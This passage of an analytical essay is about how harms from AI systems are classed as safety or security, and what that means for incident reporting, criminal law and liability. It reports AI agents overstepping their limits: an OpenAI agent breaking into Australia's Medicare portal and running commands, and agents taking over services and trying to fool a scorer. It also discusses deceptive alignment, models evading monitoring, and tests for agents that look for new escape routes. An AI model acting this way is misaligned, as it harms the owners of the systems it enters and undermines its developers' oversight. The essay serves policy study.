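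Another reason to keep misuse and misalignment apart is that a remedy for one can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably pursues its user's goals is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but it is also more useful to a terrorist. They think some approaches could in principle avoid this trade-off. If a company counted both kinds of harm as "security" because both involve an adversary, or both as "safety" because both harm the world, a single score could hide that one risk had fallen while the other had risen.

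The weak point of the scheme is the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define very broadly. A system "knows" about any factor behind its harmful output that is present in the system or its training and that the system could in principle predict, even if it can't put the factor into words. A factor qualifies if researchers could find it by training a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal numbers. If an AI system jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake because the reason for the harm lies outside the system. Rejecting loan applicants from a minority because part of the model responds to their ethnicity is misalignment, since the reason lies inside the model.

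It is odd to call the loan model an adversary, since it isn't trying to get past anybody. Ordinary defects may also fall into the same class. Shah and colleagues list incorrect training data among the internal reasons for harm, so the tumour model that learned from the clinic's wrong labels would seem to be misaligned too, though most people would say it was badly trained.

Shah and colleagues can fairly reply that they were grouping remedies, not assigning guilt. They note that the areas overlap and don't cover everything, and that they chose the short definition for simplicity. The broad sense of "knowingly" suits their main remedy, *informed oversight*, in which overseers try to learn everything the system "knew" when it produced an output. Such oversight would expose the loan model's bias as well as the car's interest in cameras. But anyone who wants to use the word "adversary" to predict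 how a system will behave needs a narrower class. Shah and colleagues describe one, *deceptive alignment*, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't share and deliberately takes power from people to achieve it. The red-light car and the agents at Hugging Face both fall somewhere between the loan model and a deceptively aligned system.

The scheme also leaves out some harms that the split by intent covers. It defines both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's wishes. If a criminal gang trains its own model to commit fraud and the model does so, nobody has acted against the developer's wishes, so the fraud is neither misuse nor misalignment. Under the split by intent, the fraud is a security matter because the gang intends harm.

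### Asking whether the cause adapts

Intent matters to an engineer mainly as a sign that somebody will look for ways round a protection. It may be simpler to drop intent and ask whether the source of the harm changes its behaviour when blocked.

A system can find a rare flaw by trial and error without wanting anything bad. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. In the car example, the pattern is that good drivers get few fines.

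- **Regressional.** The measure is only loosely related to the goal. Some careful drivers get fines, and some bad ones are lucky.
- **Extremal.** Hard optimisation reaches unusual cases where the relationship no longer holds. Among cars that almost never get fined, the best scores may belong to those that have learned where the cameras are.
- **Causal.** The measure and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other. Paying off a driver's fines doesn't improve his driving.
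- **Adversarial.** Someone deliberately games the measure, for example by covering his number plate.

Only the adversarial kind involves an adversary, but the extremal kind can produce much the same behaviour through selection alone. Suppose a carmaker has 1,000 versions of its software, of which 990 stop at every red light and ten run the light wherever there is no camera. If the carmaker picks a version at random, it has a 1% chance of getting one of the ten. If it picks the fastest version with no fines, it is certain to get one, since running lights saves time and these versions do it only where there are no cameras. No person or program set out to break the law, yet the car that goes on sale behaves as if it knew how to avoid being caught.

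*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when training pushes a model hard towards a high score from an imperfect scorer. It uses "adversarial" for cases in which the model itself manipulates the scorer. According to the paper, the models of the time were too weak for this to be likely, but later ones might be capable of it. Four years later, the agents in OpenAI's test spent days trying to fool a scorer that they expected but that did not exist.

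Things other than adversaries also adapt. Bacteria in a hospital, for example, become resistant to an antibiotic without intending to. A defender of the adaptation test can accept that it groups bacteria with adversaries. If a hospital kept relying on one antibiotic because bacteria aren't malicious, it would be making the mistake the test is supposed to prevent.

A saboteur who plants one bomb and never returns is a harder case. He makes only one attempt, so he never changes tactics and seems to count as a cause that doesn't adapt, like the weather. But he probably studied the guards' rounds before choosing his spot. The test therefore has to be whether the cause *would* have acted differently if the protection had been different, and by that standard he adapts. This is close to the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues, which also involves changing something in the world and checking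 for a different response. They want to identify what a system is aiming at, whereas a defender may only need to know that it will try again.

### Starting from the loss

Analysts can also postpone the question of causes altogether. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) move the focus of security analysis from the threat that sets off a loss to the system structure that allowed the system to become vulnerable. Karanikas takes the contrast between benevolent and malevolent people from them, but they were describing how experts traditionally see their jobs. They think it may never be possible to establish what the person behind a loss intended, and that the intent may not matter if engineers concentrate on preventing the loss.

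Their method, STPA-Sec, adapts a technique for finding hazards and works from the top down. For the car, the analysis might run as follows:

1. Name the loss to prevent. Here, it is an injury at a junction.
2. Name the state that could lead to it. The car is in the junction while the cross traffic has a green light.
3. Map who or what controls the car, including the driving software, the brakes, the owner and the carmaker's update server.
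4. Find the commands that could produce the dangerous state. A command can be harmful when given, missing when needed, badly timed, or stopped too soon or too late. "Go" on a red light is harmful when given.
5. Ask how each command could come about, including deliberately.

The analysis considers causes only in its final step, so safety and security engineers can work together until then. A hacker, a faulty camera lens and a learned habit could all lead to "go" on red, and a separate device that holds the brakes whenever the light is red would guard against all three. Leveson (2020) defends this approach by arguing that people can define "safety" and "security" to include or exclude whatever they like, so a definition should be judged by whether it helps to solve the problem.

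The objection is that a protection can't be equally strong against every cause. Like the independent emergency brake in the comparison with Stuxnet, this device protects only as well as it is isolated, and the learned habit means isolating it from the car's own driving software as well as from hackers. OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's shared services, so the worry is realistic. An analyst would catch the problem in Young and Leveson's last step, which asks about deliberate causes. That step needs a small change for AI agents, because a cause that searches for gaps can arise without anyone acting deliberately, and an analyst who listed only human attackers and random faults would miss it.

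### Telling adaptation from chance

People can often test whether a cause adapts, but they usually can't test for malice. Three kinds of evidence seem most useful for testing adaptation.

Suppose software agents escape a sandbox by three routes, using each about ten times in every 1,000 runs, and the developer closes one. If the escapes were random faults, the other two routes should still produce about 20 escapes in the next 1,000 runs. If the agents look for another way when one fails, the total might go back up to 30. Random faults that average 20 would produce 30 or more only about 2% of the time, so 30 escapes would be fairly strong evidence of adaptation. A total of 22 or 23 would be only weak evidence, and the developer would need to run more tests.

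Changing what a system can see can show whether its behaviour depends on being watched. Suppose the car has run 20 red lights, all at junctions without cameras, and that 60% of the city's junctions have none. If the car were equally likely to run a light at any junction, the chance of this pattern would be 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the car may still not be responding to cameras. The city may have put them at its busiest junctions, where any car is more likely to be waiting behind others. The carmaker can test this by moving the cameras. If the offences shift to the junctions that have lost their cameras, the car is responding to the cameras. If they stay at the same junctions, something about the roads is responsible.

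**Giving the system what it seems to want.** This is Ward and colleagues' test. OpenAI could rerun its test in a sealed copy of the environment, tell the agents truthfully how the scorer works, and see whether they still try to get out. The information wouldn't affect a random fault. The experiment would also check the agents' chains of thought, which may not give their real reasons. The example of Louis and his two victims is relevant because most of the chains gave several reasons. An agent told about the scorer might still try to get out because it wanted a solution to its task, so agents would need both the information and a solution before a lack of change meant much. As with GPT-4 and the explosive, the new information might also change something else, such as whether the agents realised they were in a test.

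None of these experiments shows where the adaptation happened. A car may have learned in training to run lights only where it sees no camera, and then stopped learning. If the city hides its cameras, such a car will go on running lights and collecting fines. The next version will change if the carmaker trains it on those fines. In that case the training process is searching for gaps, and the right response is to change the training. An agent that tries a second route within minutes of finding the first one closed is searching on its own, and the people who run the system need to be able to stop it within minutes too.

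### What the split by direction needs

Dividing by the direction of harm requires no theory of machine intent to assign a label. The car injured a cyclist, so the harm went outward and the case is a safety matter, whether the car was pursuing an aim, had a defect or was following a habit its makers selected by accident. The break-in was a safety matter for OpenAI and a security matter for Hugging Face, whatever the agents wanted.

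The question comes back when someone has to decide whether the model is inside or outside the boundary. For misaligned models, Shah and colleagues recommend treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, an idea they take from computer security. A company that follows this advice restricts what its own model can reach and monitors what it does. Under the split by direction, this places the model outside the boundary, so if it damages the company's computers, it is an outside threat to them. If the company trusts the model and leaves it inside, the same damage has no label. Whether to trust the model depends on evidence about how it behaves when something blocks it, so the adaptation test can affect the label indirectly.

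Whether something is searching for failures also affects the choice between testing for average and for worst-case failures, which the direction of harm alone doesn't settle. A carmaker that wants to protect cyclists needs to know whether its car, or the process that trained it, has been searching for unwatched junctions.

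## What the label changes in incident reports, law and liability

Testing whether a car responds to cameras could take months, but a company may have only days to report an incident after discovering it. Legislators therefore have to choose what a company must know before it has to report. They face a different choice in criminal law, which normally punishes people only for what they meant or knew.

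### Which incidents companies must report

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025 for developers of *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of incident:

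- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

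Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by committing certain acts without meaningful human oversight.

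California's list of reportable safety incidents includes stolen weights, which are a security matter whether safety and security are divided by intent or by direction of harm. The theft counts only if it leads to injury. If a spy copies a model and keeps it on a server abroad, the developer has nothing to report under this definition until somebody gets hurt. California therefore comes close to labelling a chain of events by the last time harm crosses the system boundary. However, a developer must report deception by a model even if no harm has followed.

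The definition applies regardless of motive. If an employee copies the weights onto his own laptop without permission so that he can work at the weekend, and this leads to a death, the incident counts just as a theft would. The legislature's introductory findings divide catastrophic risks into "malicious uses and malfunctions", but the definition doesn't use this division.

Intent matters again for the acts that a model might commit without human oversight, which are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". A human who takes money by mistake isn't a thief. Suppose an AI agent at a bank moves $1.2 billion of customers' money into the wrong account. If it misread the account number, it resembles a careless clerk. If it moved the money to improve its own performance score, it looks more like an embezzler. To choose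 between these comparisons, someone has to decide what the agent was aiming at. The phrase about deceptive techniques also depends on a model's purpose, since the techniques must serve to subvert controls. The passwords Claude made up in the GTG-1002 campaign were false, but nothing suggests that they helped it escape Anthropic's monitoring.

Most misuse falls outside the act. The GTG-1002 operators approved the main steps of their campaign, so it is hard to say that Claude acted with no meaningful human oversight, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Fraud involving a thousand fake invoices falls even further outside the act.

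The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used a broader term, "safety incident". It covered the theft, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, a model acting without a user's request, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The event did not have to injure anyone or involve malicious intent.

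The final version uses "critical safety incident" instead. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes deceptive models in almost the same words as California's act. It also describes a duty to report within 24 hours when someone's life is in danger. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. In the newsletter version of the alert, Pozza, Scott and White report that the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's but gave developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, while California gives them 15 days.

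Both states require the same four pieces of information in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. Neither state's list includes motive. IRMI, a publisher of guidance on risk and insurance, sets out New York's list.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The act defines a "serious incident" by its results, regardless of intent: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code sets deadlines for a company's initial report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to fifteen for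 serious harm to health or property. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, and the code's examples include the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, so the same deadline applies whether a thief copies a model or the model copies itself.

Companies that sign the code must decide which attackers their security protections are meant to stop, including insiders. Theft or sabotage by the models themselves counts as an insider threat under the code, which is close to Shah and colleagues' advice to treat a model as an untrusted insider. The AI Act's preamble also lists accidental leaks among the things cybersecurity protection should consider, so "security" in European law covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

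| | California (New York's final act is similar) | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Only if someone is killed or injured | Yes, if the breach is serious |
| Misuse | Only at catastrophic scale, mainly weapons | Only if it leads to one of the listed harms |
| Loss of control | If someone is killed or injured, or a catastrophe follows | If a listed harm follows, or the model copies out its own weights |
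| Model deceives its developer | Yes, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Not by itself |
| Human intent required | No | No |

Naming the events this way means nobody has to agree on what "safety" covers. Experience with medical devices suggests this is worthwhile. Qi and colleagues recount that American manufacturers already had to follow a risk-management framework for safety, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

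### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

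OpenAI notified the agency that the model had found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted data, or set up lasting access.

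| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 92 |

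Some of this delay had to do with labels. OpenAI's security team reported a "security vulnerability" to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Outside researchers send agencies similar notices when they find a weakness, but this one came from the company whose model had already used the weakness. It went unread for about 36 hours, until the daily check. A clearer heading might have got it read sooner, although the remaining delays inside the government would probably have been much the same.

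Officials and the company went on to use the language of both safety and security. The *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes a model "undertaking mis-aligned activity" that resulted in "a cyber incident". This puts the cause in safety terms and the result in security terms, which fits the events well. The government's media release in November was less restrained and described "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident unacceptable but said its effect on privacy was minor.

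OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), its apology of 28 September, admits that models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and calls this "a new kind of cyber incident". OpenAI filed the post under "Safety" but had filed its July announcement about Hugging Face under "Security", although in both cases its own agents had broken into someone else's computers.

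The information from the parliamentary inquiry comes from testimony and written answers. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the joint select committee on AI on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about similar incidents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. He called the breach accidental and said that OpenAI had held back because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". He said the company had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information.

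Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that the decision to notify was at their discretion. The American laws would probably not have helped. If their reporting periods had started on 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August and California's 15 days on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the event would hardly qualify as a critical safety incident, because nobody was injured, the damage was small, and the published accounts don't describe the model deceiving OpenAI. A report would also have gone to officials in California or New York, not to Services Australia, which had to fix the vulnerability.

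### Crimes that require a guilty mind

A person can break the main computer-crime laws without wanting to hurt anybody. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the basic offence is making a computer do something with intent to get into a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Australia's Criminal Code has a similar offence for restricted data. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information as a result. A student who reads a hospital's files out of curiosity could be guilty under all three.

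Intent in criminal law is narrower than in the split by intent. Karanikas wants intent to refer to the harmful outcome, while in these offences it mostly concerns the entry to the computer. American law goes furthest, because someone who deliberately breaks into a computer and damages it can be guilty of an offence even if he was merely careless about the damage or didn't foresee it. Britain and Australia also have more serious offences that depend on the person's attitude to the damage, and recklessness is enough for some of them.

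In the GTG-1002 campaign, the operators sent Claude into other people's networks knowing that they had no permission. Their use of an AI agent makes no difference to their guilt. On 19 June, an agent gained the same kind of access, but no person is known to have wanted it to. Its task, set by an employee or a program, was to research medical spending. The agent looked for another way in after it failed to get what it needed from one agency's website, and it may well have intended the access in Ward and colleagues' sense. But a prosecutor can't charge it, because it isn't a legal person.

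Under Australia's Criminal Code, a court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" an offence, for instance through a corporate culture that tolerated it. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI ran a model on the open internet without the usual safeguards. But giving a model too much freedom is quite different from permitting it to break into a health agency, and the argument looks much more like one about negligence.

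Published accounts disagree about whether the breach was illegal. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's report, claims that the agent broke no current law. Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), an Arabic report that draws on the Associated Press, describes the point as unclear. HeadTopics also reports that the police told the inquiry in writing that they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. An agency that believes it has suffered an accident has little reason to report a crime, and without a report nobody investigates whether it was one.

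In November 2026 the government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations. One was that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a company could be guilty if a model it developed "engages in harmful conduct" and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

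Similar offences already exist for bribery. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. The person who paid the bribe must have intended it, but the company need not have. The Australian proposal goes further by replacing the guilty employee with a model's "harmful conduct". The offence would therefore require no guilty mind and would not depend on a theory of machine intent. Much will depend on what counts as reasonable steps, which Ayres and Balkin would also ask.

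The proposal is still only for officials to consider, and the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny, Albanese didn't directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws. The blog also quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter.

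### Who pays for an accident and for a crime

A person who sues a company for negligence has to show, roughly, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. She doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm, but whether someone else acted deliberately can still decide the case, because it affects whether the company's failure counts as the cause.

Qi and colleagues compare two companies under American law. If the first puts no guardrails on its model and the model's failure injures someone, a court could, with some caveats, find the company liable. If the second installs the best guardrails known in the industry and a user bypasses them to do harm, the user's act may break the causal link between the company and the injury. The second company can also argue that it didn't fall short of any standard, because there is no settled practice for stopping such attacks.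 Qi and colleagues described liability for AI as murky in 2024.

The comparison changes both the presence of a malicious user and the quality of the precautions, so it would be more informative to hold the precautions fixed. Suppose two carmakers leave the same data port unprotected. In one car, random interference through the port makes the brakes fail, and in the other, a hacker uses the port to disable them. Only the second carmaker can blame someone else, and it has a reasonable argument if no one could have foreseen the attack. But American courts don't excuse a careless defendant every time a crime intervenes. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a defendant who was careless because someone was likely to act in a certain way isn't excused when that person does so, even if the act is a crime. A hotel that leaves its guests' doors without locks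 can't escape liability merely because the thief was a criminal. An unprotected port on a car is a fairly close comparison.

A criminal's involvement can also affect how much the victim collects. Suppose a cyclist has lost $1 million, and a jury assigns 20% of the responsibility to the carmaker and 80% to a hacker whom nobody can find. She gets $200,000 if each defendant owes only its own share, and the full $1 million if the carmaker must also cover the hacker's. American states differ on this, so the label on the hacker's conduct could change the amount she collects by $800,000 in one state and not at all in another.

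Europe has moved towards ignoring the difference. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of negligence, and its liability to the victim isn't reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. If the weakness made the car defective, the victim of the hacked car would be in much the same position as the victim of the wet road. But only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury or damage to private property, so neither Services Australia nor Hugging Face could use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in.

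Emergent misbehaviour leaves a developer without an outsider to blame. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, no user had tricked it and no hacker had altered it. OpenAI could argue that the agent's conduct was unforeseeable, though that would be harder to argue for each incident after the first. It could also point to the weakness in the government's server, but intruders don't usually escape liability by blaming poor security. Under Qi and colleagues' analysis, the case belongs with the company whose own model failed, though the result would depend on what precautions the company had taken and whether anybody suffered a legally recognised loss.

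A company would therefore rather have an incident treated as an accident in a criminal court, since an accident involves no guilty mind, but in a negligence case it may prefer to have it treated as an attack, since an attacker can take some or all of the blame. A company with both courts in mind has reason to word its first incident report carefully or to put off writing it.

### When a report has to wait for a finding about intent

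OpenAI understandably wanted more facts, but they were expensive to gather. Its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By early October, according to Information Age, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misalignment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. If a company could wait to report an incident until it understood why an agent had acted, it could delay for months and give an honest reason for doing so.

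Meanwhile the victim is exposed. From 12 August to 10 September, OpenAI knew that the Medicare portal would carry out a stranger's instructions, and Services Australia didn't. Services Australia could have closed the hole without an explanation of the agent's reasons, and until it was closed, anyone else who found it could have used it. Burke, as HeadTopics reports, said that the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. The 29 days OpenAI took were nearly 70 times as long. This is a rough comparison because Burke was describing known vulnerabilities, and this one may have been known only to OpenAI.

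The victim of an incident also tends to lack the evidence about motive. It has logs of what reached its computers, while the developer has the agent's instructions and chain of thought. Hugging Face saw an attack and assumed that a person had ordered it. If a law had required the victim to report only crimes and the developer to report only malfunctions, Hugging Face would have filed a report based on that mistaken assumption, and OpenAI would have filed nothing until it connected its agents with the break-in.

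A reporting duty that depends on intent can even discourage investigation, because a company that must report deliberate breaches but not accidental ones benefits from stopping while the breach still seems "probably accidental". Requiring a report on reasonable suspicion of an incident reduces this problem. New York's 2025 bill started its 72-hour reporting deadline when a developer learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The European code applies when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. Both still require some judgment about what happened, but not about intent.

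A reporting duty without a test of intent could produce too many reports if it had no threshold for effects. If a developer had five billion agent runs to review and one in a million involved unauthorised access, it would owe 5,000 reports, most of them about trivial events such as a model opening a page it should have left alone. Regulators can set the threshold at effects such as running commands on someone else's server or reading non-public files. The Medicare agent did both on the first day. California's threshold of death or bodily injury also limits the number of reports, but it would have excluded this case.

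Motive becomes more useful after the first report. If a criminal sent the agent, the police need to find him, and he may come back. If nobody sent it, the developer needs to change the agent's training or sandbox. California and New York let a developer amend its report as it learns more, so a company can state that an agent ran commands on a server without permission and explain the cause later.

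The cause also affects who should see the report. Qi and colleagues note that when American officials considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, safety techniques were often easier to transfer than security ones. A report on the Medicare breach contains both kinds of information. Other developers could learn from how a model doing a research task came to break into a server, but the instructions that made the server obey it should stay secret until every similar server is fixed. California exempts developers' reports from its public records law and, from January 2027, will publish a yearly summary with the details anonymised. This keeps the vulnerabilities secret, but other developers may wait up to a year for a summary from which they learn little.

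A company that reports quickly may give prosecutors evidence against itself. The Australian review recommends exploring protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to the country's existing limits on how officials may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. Those limits suit cyberattacks, where the reporting company is normally the victim. Here the company disclosing the break-in may also be responsible for it, and the government would be promising leniency before it knew how much the company was to blame.
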